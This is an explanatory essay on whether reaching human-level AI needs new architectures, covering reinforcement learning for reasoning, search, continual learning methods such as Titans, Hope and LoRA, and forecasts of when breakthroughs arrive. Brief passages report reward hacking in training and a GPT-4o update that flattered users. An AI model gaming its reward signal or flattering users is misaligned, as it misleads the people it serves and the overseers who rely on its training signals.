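Models trained by reinforcement learning easily outperformed the base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models often solved more problems when each had a few hundred. A base model that is right 1% of the time on a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning seemed to have made good solutions common but eliminated some rare ones.

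Two later studies qualify the finding. Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a base model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and that this is more likely when it gets hundreds of tries. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, most of the base models' advantage disappeared. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer than usual, and it learned to solve some tasks that its base model failed on every try.

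DeepSeek's own researchers lean towards the first view. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that pre-trained models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that hard questions and a reliable checker can unlock this potential.

Neither answer supports the case for a new architecture, because a transformer learned the ability either way, whether in pre-training or in reinforcement learning. The dispute matters more for how far reinforcement learning can go. If it can only make rare successes common, developers will need better pre-training to solve problems that a base model never gets right.

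### Tasks without a checkable answer

DeepSeek's results show how little the benefit of training on checkable answers spread to other tasks at first. The developers built the final R1 in stages and tested the model after each one. Guo and colleagues give scores from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 |
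| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers) | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The mathematics score rose by 15 points. Of the two scores for general helpfulness, one rose by about six points and the other fell by four. The score on AlpacaEval, one of the helpfulness tests, later reached 87.6, but only after the developers added general training examples and rewards based on human preferences.

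Those rewards come from a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while the answers stop improving. DeepSeek used no such network for reasoning problems, and in the last round of training it used one only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Nature Asia also lists software engineering among the areas where R1 had not improved much.

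That was in early 2025, and models have since become much better at software and office work. That progress may have come from training on one type of work after another, with little transfer between them. The evidence that reasoning needed no new architecture is therefore strongest for problems with clear answers, and weaker for problems that call for taste or strategy.

### Explicit and learned search

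Many people expected reasoning to require search as a separate component. The model for this was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It combined neural networks with a tree search, which worked roughly like this:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't yet examined.
2. One network suggests good next moves, and another estimates who is winning.
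3. The program passes that estimate back along the path and updates the average value of every move on it.
4. After thousands of repetitions, it plays the move it has explored most.

To decide which move to follow, the version called AlphaGo Zero (2017) picks the one with the highest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's estimate of how promising the move is, N is how often the program has visited the position, n is how often it has tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as n grows, so the program gradually shifts to moves it has tried less often. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with this search and 3,055 without it. That gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

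Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 was "an RL-trained system in the same vein as AlphaGo", with pieces of reasoning as its moves. Chollet suggested something similar about o3 in December 2024. OpenAI staff said both were LLMs trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried tree search without much success. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a Go position, which has at most 361 moves, and DeepSeek couldn't train a network to judge half-finished reasoning reliably.

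Reasoning models instead search within a single text. They try an approach, judge it, drop it and try another, with the earlier attempts still available in the text. No outside program keeps a search tree or counts visits to its nodes, and nothing guarantees that the model covers the alternatives. The advantage of this kind of search is its flexibility. Guo and colleagues note that R1 writes less on easy problems and more on hard ones, although it still writes more than it needs to on some simple questions.

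A model can also write a search program when it needs one. In a separate test described by ARC Prize, Astra could run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for the fights, one for the moving patrols, and finally one to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The search was explicit, but the model built it during the game, so its developers didn't have to design it into the architecture.

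### How Chollet and LeCun have answered

Chollet quickly changed his assessment when o3 did well on his first benchmark. He called it a surprising and important advance and said it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models couldn't, though he also said it wasn't AGI. He suspected that o3 was searching through possible programs written in words, so he could see the result as support for his own research programme. If learned search counts as search, he was right that LLMs needed it, although he had expected it would have to come from outside them and it didn't.

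ARC Prize has also admitted that one of its predictions was wrong. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now credits Astra with "meaningful progress towards generalization". It is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, which according to Faisal will test whether AI can invent new ideas. Planning another test is consistent with what ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, which was that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

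LeCun has conceded less. At an Nvidia conference in March 2025, he argued that real reasoning happens in an abstract representation, and that generating long strings of tokens and picking the good ones is a hopelessly wasteful substitute. Astra's program for checking its predictions is an exception to his complaint that agents can't foresee the results of their actions, but it comes from a small world with exact rules, which a robot handling wet dishes doesn't have.

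His complaint about waste has held up better than his claim about ability. The planners that Gemini narrowly beat run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, while Gemini needs a data centre. Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, whereas ARC Prize had paid its human players about $13 per game. But costs are falling fast. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports the company's claim that the newer model scored higher on a test of professional work for less than a third of the cost.

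## Memory and learning after training

When researchers list what LLMs still lack, continual learning comes up most often. Storing long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero in the 2025 audit, is only part of it. *Continual Learning*, a blog essay, separates storing an experience from learning from it. It mentions a household robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A log would fix that, but wouldn't by itself make the robot better at looking after plants.

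### Four kinds of memory

Suppose a company hires Nadia to handle customer complaints. On her second day, her manager tells her to always reply to one customer, a hospital, by phone. In her second week, she promises three customers the wrong delivery date and discovers that the company's database is unreliable for foreign orders. By the end of the month, she can usually tell from the first few lines which complaints will end in a lawsuit, although she can't explain how. An AI doing the same job could keep these lessons in four places.

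The context window is the text that a model can draw on at once. If the whole month fits, the window contains the manager's instruction and the three wrong promises word for word, along with the examples of dangerous complaints. But the model has to work out the pattern in those examples again each time it reads them. All of this disappears when the session ends, unless other software saves it.

Notes outside the model are files that it writes and later searches (the search is called retrieval). They can last for years, and a person can read and correct them. The rule about the hospital survives if the model wrote it down and the search finds it. Nadia's feel for dangerous complaints mostly doesn't survive, because she can't put it into words. A note such as "watch for customers who quote exact dates" captures only a little of it.

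Compressed state is the fixed-size summary that state-space and linear-attention layers carry forward. It might preserve the usual tone of the complaints and the most common problems, using the same compute per token no matter how much text accumulates over the month. But the summary loses detail, so the model might treat the hospital as special without retaining the rule about phoning. The next session normally starts with an empty state.

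Lasting changes to the weights come closest to what happens in Nadia's brain. Training on the month's complaints could make the model better at spotting the dangerous ones without examples in its prompt, and it would keep that skill in later sessions. But it might get the hospital's name wrong, and nobody can correct an individual fact directly in the weights. The training might also damage something the model already knew.

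A system can combine all four. Keeping more in the context window can make a big difference by itself, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

### Why updating the weights is hard

Training on new material tends to overwrite what a network learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Consider a network that multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Its old task is to output 10 when both inputs are 1, and it does this with both weights at 5. Its new task is to output 8 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on the new task alone raises the first weight to 8 but leaves the second at 5, because the second weight has no effect on the error when its input is 0. The network now outputs 13 on the old task. Weights of 8 and 2 would solve both tasks, but the new data provides no signal to lower the second weight.

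The most direct remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples in with the new ones, but the developer then has to store the old data and pay to train on it again. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Another option is to freeze the original network and train a small addition to it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by representing the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers and thin tables 16 numbers wide, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million. This lowers the cost of the update but also limits how much the model can learn.

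Useful feedback is scarce too. Reasoning models learned from problems whose answers a program could check, but if nobody complains about one of Nadia's replies, it may have been excellent, or the customer may have given up. Training on users' approval also has side effects. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and said that a new reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

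That update went wrong even though OpenAI had tested it before release. A model that changed every hour would need new tests every hour, including whether it still refused dangerous requests. Someone could also deliberately teach it bad habits.

Finally, one set of weights serves millions of people. If the model learned from everyone at once, one company's secrets could appear in the model's answers to a competitor. Separate copies would avoid that, but a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so copies for a million customers would take up about 670 petabytes. A LoRA addition for each customer is far smaller, so it is the more realistic way to personalise a model's weights.

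### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example, is a separate problem from making the learning last. A model could retain everything it learned and still need a thousand corrections where Nadia needs one, or it could understand a correction immediately and lose it overnight.

LLMs need far more text than people do. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day would reach about 220 million words in 20 years. A training set of 20 trillion tokens contains roughly 15 trillion words, almost 70,000 times as many. Reinforcement learning is also inefficient. DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed millions of attempts, and the reward for each one carried very little information, whereas Nadia's manager can tell her what was wrong with a reply and why.

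Amodei told Patel that he finds this gap puzzling but doubts that it matters. People are born with brains that evolution has already shaped, whereas a model starts from random weights. He therefore places pre-training somewhere between evolution and human learning. He added that a trained model learns well from whatever is in its context window.

Patel asked why, in that case, companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a particular office program. Amodei again answered that broad training produces general skills. That may be true, but it doesn't fully answer the question, because a new employee can learn how office software generally works from just a few programs. LLMs currently learn efficiently in the context window, but that learning is temporary, and the lasting learning in their weights is inefficient.

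### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model trained to imitate a learning system doesn't gain that system's ability to keep learning. His example is a program that teaches itself the Atari game Breakout, changing its own weights over a million rounds of practice. Suppose a transformer trains on a record of this practice until it can predict the program's moves, and its weights are then frozen. To keep imitating the program as the program improves, the transformer would have to work out the effects of the program's next million weight changes, using only the temporary values that its fixed layers compute. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice.

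In the comments, Byrnes proposes a test with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Developers would remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject into the context window. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, for instance, someone must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, what a matrix is. A person spends weeks on each idea and starts the next chapter with a changed brain, whereas the model's weights stay the same throughout, and it has only a fixed number of layers to build each idea on the one before.

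One commenter replied that a model can get around this limit by writing notes. It could work out what a matrix is, explain it in its own words and build on that explanation later. The stored keys and values for the explanation would then work much like updated weights. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook material, and that a model that can't understand eigenvectors from the books won't understand them from its notes either.

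Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes enough steps can imitate any computer, including one running a learning algorithm, which rules out the strongest version of Byrnes's claim. Byrnes accepts the proof but considers it irrelevant to what real LLMs will do. His reply about notes is weaker than it sounds, because a note can be easier to understand than the text that led to it, and reinforcement learning can reward models for writing such notes. But nobody has shown that a model can learn a whole new field this way.

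Neither side has clean evidence. One commenter cited research in which a network trained on another program's learning history seemed to do better than the program itself. Byrnes pointed out that the network had probably seen later and better play than the published chart showed. Someone who beats a video game boss in two tries after watching a friend take 20 has learned how to beat that boss, but not necessarily how to learn. The commenter agreed they had misread the chart. As a better experiment, Byrnes suggested cutting off the training record while the program is still playing badly and seeing whether the network keeps improving beyond anything it has seen.

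In March 2026, he also cited mathematicians' view that LLMs had not come up with useful new concepts. That was before OpenAI's hundreds of mathematics manuscripts and the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His evidence from mathematics needs updating, but these results don't refute him, because solving an open problem doesn't always require a new concept.

Even if Byrnes is right, his argument covers less than its title suggests. It concerns imitation, but current LLMs also go through reinforcement learning. He admitted in the comments that he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between several claims. He also believes that changes to post-training won't produce a real continual learner, but he doesn't argue for this in the article. His argument leaves open the possibility that a model could learn through an added procedure that changes its weights, an approach several research groups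 are taking.

### The case for long context and notes

Amodei described only one method for continual learning to Patel, a more modest one: a longer context window. He called this an engineering problem, not a research problem. A million tokens is already days or weeks of reading for a person. Patel objected that context windows had grown from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023, then stayed roughly the same for about two years, and that models get worse when the text is very long. Amodei said this decline can happen when developers train a model on short texts and then use it on long ones.

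The storage problem has since become much smaller. If Nadia takes in 50,000 words a day, she takes in a million words in a working month, or about 1.3 million tokens. Six months comes to about 8 million tokens, which would take up about seven gigabytes at the 890 bytes per token that DeepSeek reports for V4.1-Flash. Making good use of the text is harder, because a model with the full record still has to connect a complaint from March with three similar ones from October.

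Amodei also thinks an AI can often look things up instead of remembering them. Patel asked when an AI could match a video editor who had spent six months learning his tastes. Amodei imagined an AI that controls a computer, studies Patel's old interviews and the history of his edits, reads what viewers have said and questions his staff. He said people rarely complain that coding agents don't know a company's code, because the agents read it.

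This works when someone has recorded what the AI needs to know. The edit history shows which joke Patel cut, but not that he cut it because the guest looked uncomfortable. An AI can ask about one decision like this, but experienced editors make hundreds of them on their own.

Others would make small changes to the model's weights. In the discussion of Byrnes's article, one commenter suggested letting a model learn something in context, then training it on the results so that it no longer needs the text in its context. Another pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026. It trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a LoRA, a small addition to the weights, that contains the document's information, with no separate training run. Byrnes called such ideas "cool" but said they didn't count as real continual learning.

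### What researchers have built

Titans, from researchers at Google, replaces the table of numbers in linear attention with a small neural network. As the model reads, this network learns to produce each token's value from its key, and its weights change after every error. A surprising passage causes a larger error, and so a larger change.

The same group then introduced Hope in *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). They point out that a transformer has only two speeds of memory. Attention responds to every token, while the feed-forward layers, the small networks that process each token separately and hold much of the model's knowledge, never change after training. Hope adds speeds in between. Some of its feed-forward layers update often, so they adapt and forget quickly, while others update rarely and keep what they learn for longer. A slower layer can also restore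 some of what a faster one has lost. A version of Titans sits in front of these layers, generating some of its own learning targets and adjusting how fast it learns.

With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. Hope was worse than the transformer at exact recall. When the researchers hid several labelled items in a text of 16,000 tokens and asked for one of them, the transformer found it 61% of the time, Hope 15% and Titans 8%. A version of Hope that kept standard attention also scored 61%, so the multi-speed layers don't damage recall.

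Their most relevant test used Kalamang and Manchu, two languages with very few speakers. Models had to learn both languages from material in the context, one after the other, and then translate from each into English. An ordinary model could learn each language separately, but lost most of its gains when it learned them in sequence. Hope with three extra levels of memory learned them in sequence and scored almost as well as the ordinary model had on each language separately. The researchers also added this kind of memory to existing Llama 3 models of up to eight billion parameters, using 15 billion tokens of further training, and tested them on learning new categories of text. An LLM can therefore acquire this kind of memory after pre-training, although sorting banking queries into categories is much simpler than learning a job.

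Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, changed the architecture much less. They used a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, and had it keep training on the text as it read. After each batch of b tokens (about a thousand), it updates its weights W by the usual rule,

W_new = W − η × (average gradient of the prediction error over the b tokens)

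where η sets the size of the step. Simply continuing to train an ordinary model this way helped very little in a small trial. The researchers therefore changed the original training so that it rewarded weights that would predict well after such updates, in effect training the model to be a good learner.

To limit forgetting, only the last quarter of the layers change, and each of those has a second, fixed part that preserves older knowledge. Updating after every token made training unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts Hope to images, limits the size of each step to address a similar risk.

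With three billion parameters and texts of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted the next token slightly better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. But when the researchers hid a passkey in the text, the model found it only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. The model's 8,000-token window covers 6% of the text, so it probably found the key only when the key was still inside the window. It had learned what helped it predict the text in general and lost the exact details. In Nadia's job, it might pick up the company's style but forget which customer wants a phone call. Its weights also reset for each new text, so its memory works like compressed state even though the weights change.

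Sparse memory updates are meant to change a model permanently. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a model with a large look-up table, where each token uses only a few entries. Training on new facts changes only the entries that those facts use unusually heavily. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by 89% after ordinary training on new facts and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse updates, which taught it the new facts equally well. This is the most direct progress on catastrophic forgetting, although remembering facts is easier than learning a skill.

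| Approach | What it changes | How long the learning lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Mostly the surrounding system, plus training on long texts | One session, unless saved |
| Saved notes | Surrounding system | Until someone deletes them |
| Titans | Architecture | One text |
| Hope | Architecture | One text or a short series of tasks, in published tests |
| Test-time training | Mainly training | One text |
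| Doc-to-LoRA | Training of a second network | As long as the addition stays attached |
| Sparse memory updates | Architecture and training | Lasting |

Most of these models are tiny by current standards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 1,200 times as many parameters as the largest Hope model trained from scratch. Promising results at small scale often don't hold at large scale.

Products have mostly taken the simpler route. The main chat assistants' memory features save information from past conversations and put it back into the context. Cursor's developer said in September 2025 that it retrains the coding tool's autocomplete model using data on which suggestions programmers accept, and releases new versions several times a day. This model does learn from use, but everyone gets the same version, and an accepted suggestion is unusually clear feedback.

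Continual learning is further along in narrow industrial systems. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature that MVTec added to its factory-vision software to help it adapt to changing production. Feuerriegel's *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The methods had to learn each new configuration without keeping all the old sensor data, and they cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. These systems have two advantages over a general assistant. They do one job, and the factory eventually finds out whether a machine broke down.

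### What would count as a solution

Patel's comparison of a human editor with an AI after six months on the job is a good starting point for a test, because it lets the AI use any kind of memory. It needs some controls, though.

The AI should run on the same base model throughout, since a new release halfway through would look like learning. A second copy should do the same work but return to its first-day state every morning. The difference in performance between the two copies would measure what the AI had learned on the job. Independent judges should compare both with newly hired people, without knowing who did which work, and include cases that no saved note covers. They should also repeat some first-week tasks to check for forgetting. The AI should need about as many corrections as the people do, and no engineer should prepare special training data for it.

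If an AI kept pace with the new employees for six months in several different jobs, the problem would be solved for most practical purposes. If it did so with only notes and a long context, today's architectures would be enough for learning on the job. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would still be worth running, because an AI could become excellent at handling complaints and still be unable to learn a field whose basic concepts were missing from its training.

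## How much a needed breakthrough would delay human-level AI

If learning on the job needs a method that nobody has found yet, human-level AI will have to wait for it. The length of the delay depends on how often advances of the right size arrive, how many are missing, and how long the rest of the work would take anyway. Many people conclude from the need for a breakthrough that human-level AI must be far off. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AGI needs deep scientific discoveries, that nothing suggests they are close, and that they "could easily take many decades". That is possible, but few people foresaw the changes of 2012 or 2017, so the missing discoveries could also arrive with little warning.

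### How long paradigms last

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepted the sceptics' premise that human-level AI needs a breakthrough, but argued that this matters less than they think. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* he pictures AI methods as a family tree and asks where AGI would branch off from LLMs. The brain is a neural network, so he expects AGI to be one too, and probably to use deep learning. He reads LeCun and Marcus as objecting mainly to LLMs and the transformer, which are more recent than deep learning. On that view, AGI needs an advance about as large as the transformer, which is nine years old, or at worst one as large as deep learning, which he dates from 2010.

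Alexander then uses Gott's rule, which he calls Lindy's Law, to estimate the chance of another advance of a given size within t years as t / (T + t), where T is the number of years since the last one. For the transformer, that gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For deep learning, it gives 25% within about five years and 50% within sixteen. So even someone sure that AGI needs a new paradigm should allow a 25% chance that one arrives within three to five years. Alexander points out that people who expect LLMs to be enough think AGI will take about that long.

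The comparison is uneven because it sets a 25% chance beside other people's central estimates. Someone who expects LLMs to reach AGI in four years usually means that there are even odds by then. Alexander's rule gives even odds of a successor to the transformer within nine years, so waiting for one would add about five years. He is right that AGI could still arrive by 2030 if it needs a paradigm shift, but his rule also gives a 31% chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer takes more than 20 years, and a 44% chance for one on the scale of deep learning.

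The answer also changes enormously with T. The table applies the rule to four of the landmarks on Alexander's own list.

| The missing advance is as large as | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

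Khoja and Hiscott think AGI needs a standard breakthrough, so the top row applies to their view. For someone who thinks the field went wrong by adopting layered networks, the chance of a fix by 2085 would be 50%.

Tom Davidson made a similar but more careful argument for the funder Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from little more than the fact that research had not yet produced it. He treated research as a series of trials that might have succeeded, where each trial was a year of research, a researcher-year or a unit of computing power. His central estimate was about 8%, and other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. Alexander's rule gives a figure in the same range, a 12.5% chance within ten years, if T is the whole 70-year history of AI research. With T = 9, the ten-year chance is 53%, and the rule doesn't specify which history to count. The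 two forecasts don't contradict each other, because Davidson was forecasting AGI itself and Alexander only one advance on the way to it.

The next big advance may not be the one AGI needs. For example, an architecture that made LLMs twenty times cheaper would be a worthy successor to the transformer, but it might not help them learn on the job.

Alexander thinks that, if anything, the rule overstates the wait. Discoveries get harder as a field matures, but fields also attract more researchers, and in his view the two effects have roughly cancelled out. The number of AI researchers is now growing unusually fast, and AI may soon add to their number. He also expects little delay between finding a new paradigm and using it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they have already built the data centres.

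DeepSeek's experience supports him on the last point, since the company turned an existing model into a reasoning model within four months of OpenAI's first one. But reasoning needed only a new kind of training, whereas a new architecture might run badly on chips designed for transformers, the obstacle Rush described when he explained his wager.

Alexander's last argument is that laboratories have little reason to try new paradigms while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried existing proposals, and then progress at the old pace. Something like this happened in 2012 with convolutional networks, which had been available for decades, but it would happen again only if one of today's proposals is right.

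### Counting the missing breakthroughs

Another approach is to estimate how many breakthroughs AGI still needs and how often they happen. Steve Newman, a software engineer, did this informally in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025). He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In his slow scenario, AGI needs several more breakthroughs on the scale of transformers or reasoning models, and only one arrives every few years. For AGI to arrive within three or four years, he thought the field would need at least one such breakthrough a year, probably including one in continual learning.

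No laboratory has announced an advance that large since then, so by his count the field is behind the fast schedule, even though scores on tests such as ARC-AGI-3 have risen sharply. The leading products still lack continual learning, which he singled out.

A simple calculation shows what such counts imply. Alexander's list has four landmarks from 2010 onwards: deep learning, the transformer, chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and reasoning models. That is one every four years. The figure is only illustrative, because people pick landmarks in hindsight and a count that begins with one comes out a little high. If breakthroughs arrive at a steady average rate of r per year, the chance of getting the next one within t years is

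1 − e^(−rt)

With r = 1/4, the median wait is 2.8 years, less than the four-year average because a few very long waits pull the average up.

If human-level AI needs more than one breakthrough, the delay depends on whether researchers can work on them at the same time. If they can, the delay is as long as the slowest breakthrough takes. If one breakthrough has to come before another, the delays add up. For example, researchers may not be able to work out how an AI should learn from months of experience until they have found a memory that doesn't overwrite itself.

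To delay AGI, the breakthrough must also take longer than everything else AGI needs. The last two columns below are based on the assumption that the chips, data and ordinary engineering will take five years.

| Breakthroughs needed | How researchers find them | Median wait | Chance of having them all within five years | Average delay beyond five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | | 2.8 years | 71% | 1.1 years |
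| Two | In parallel | 4.9 years | 51% | 2.1 years |
| Two | One after the other | 6.7 years | 36% | 3.7 years |
| Three | In parallel | 6.3 years | 36% | 3.0 years |
| Three | One after the other | 10.7 years | 13% | 7.2 years |

A single missing breakthrough adds little delay here, because in most cases somebody finds it while the other work is still going on. If the other work takes 20 years, the average delay is almost zero, since the chance that the breakthrough is still missing by then is below 1%. The dispute over breakthroughs should therefore matter most to people who expect everything else to be ready soon. If there is only a 50% chance that a breakthrough is needed, the average delay halves, to about seven months for one breakthrough and 3.6 years for three in sequence.

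These numbers are only as reliable as their inputs. If only every second landmark supplies something that AGI needs, each median wait doubles. The parallel rows also assume that each problem has its own researchers, who solve it at the full rate of one every four years. If the same researchers instead split their time among the problems and moved on to the remaining ones as each was solved, working in parallel would save no time.

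The rate may also rise. Suppose it starts at one in nine years, which is the transformer's record, and grows continuously at 30% a year as more researchers, more computing power and AI itself join the search. If g is the growth rate, the chance of a breakthrough within t years becomes

1 − e^(−r(e^(gt) − 1)/g)

If the rate of breakthroughs grows 30% a year, the median wait for one falls from 6.2 years to 3.5. The 30% is also an illustration, and a field that hires 30% more people doesn't necessarily make 30% more discoveries. If harder problems cancel out the extra effort, as Alexander thinks they usually have, the median stays at 6.2 years. Alexander's rule gives nine years from the same record because it allows for the possibility that the true rate is much lower.

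### Forecasts that leave breakthroughs out

The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, has no separate allowance for missing breakthroughs. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the point where AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how quickly AI would improve at "research taste", the ability to choose research directions and learn from experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wonders whether the model should include some chance each year that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend.

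Kokotajlo isn't impressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, because so many have been proved wrong in the past decade. He makes an exception for continual learning and data efficiency, and says he wouldn't be surprised if AI had come only a small part of the way to human level in these two areas. But he doubts that automating most AI research requires either one. He expects the missing paradigm shifts to follow soon after research speeds up, so in his account a breakthrough could be necessary for AGI and still hardly delay it.

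At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030 for the automated coding staff and 2031 for an AI that matches the best human researchers. He still gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI by 2050. His colleague Eli Lifland's median for the coding milestone was mid-2032, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. Three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasters had moved their dates earlier.

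The 2025 version of the group's model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier version had. Most of that shift came from rebuilding the model, not from new evidence about AI. Modeling choices can therefore move a forecast as much as one or two missing breakthroughs would.

Forecasters have long left breakthroughs out of their estimates. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated when computers would have as much processing power as a brain and assumed that researchers would find the methods by then. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg settled on the late 2020s. The AI Futures forecasters think this approach has a surprisingly good record. That is generous, because 2010 is the only one of those dates to have passed, and it was wrong. But the late-2020s forecast, which looked eccentric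 in 2000, is now close to what several AI companies expect.

These forecasters may have been right that discoveries follow computing power. Convolutional networks needed fast chips and large sets of labelled photographs before they could win the ImageNet competition in 2012, and the transformer's main advantage was making better use of parallel hardware. If cheaper computation also makes the next idea easier to find, a forecast that assumes a constant rate of breakthroughs will predict the next one too late while computing power keeps growing, and too early if that growth slows.

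### Could AI find the breakthrough itself?

Kokotajlo's forecast requires AI to do good research before it has the missing ability, which could be circular. If research depends on learning from months of failed experiments, an LLM that can't learn this way won't discover how to. He suggests substitutes for this kind of learning, such as very large collections of notes, regular updates to the weights, and pooling the experience of thousands of deployed agents.

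AI has become useful in research. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the benchmark had become too easy to distinguish between models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and people still supervised the work.

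In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. OpenAI wants a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

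*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents can work out what to try, which is a different and harder skill than reproducing a result or completing a well-defined task. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

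Two papers are a very small sample, and people who had already answered a question their own way may have judged other approaches too harshly. The agents also ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra. But this is the most direct evidence on whether AI could find a missing idea, and it suggests that in mid-2026 AI was much better at testing ideas than at coming up with them.

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows why the difference matters. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

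1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If engineering takes up half the time spent searching for a breakthrough, AI that made the engineering instantaneous would at most double the speed of the search. The median wait for one breakthrough at the four-year rate would fall from 2.8 years to 1.4. If engineering takes up 80% of the time, the search could go five times as fast, and the median wait would fall to less than seven months. Nobody has measured the share, and it could differ a lot between a new way of training a model and a new theory of learning.

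Anthropic already has a milder form of this problem. Human code review has become the new bottleneck there, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company thinks it is heading for a future in which people choose the direction and a firm of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more. It treats full self-improvement, where AI also chooses the direction, as a separate scenario.

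*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models when AI-driven research would keep speeding itself up. The answer depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. In an invented example of the simplest loop, AI that is 1% better raises research output by 0.8%, and 1% more research output improves AI by 0.5%. Multiplying these elasticities gives 0.4, so an initial improvement of 1% leads to another 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, with the gains dying away after a total of about 1.7%. If the product were above one, each round would be larger than the last.

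By their rough calculation, the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. Measured progress is consistent with this. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace, and Epoch's index shows no clear new acceleration. But even a loop that dies away shortens the wait. In the example above, an AI that doubles the speed of the search would save more than a year without starting an explosion.

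### A later but more sudden arrival

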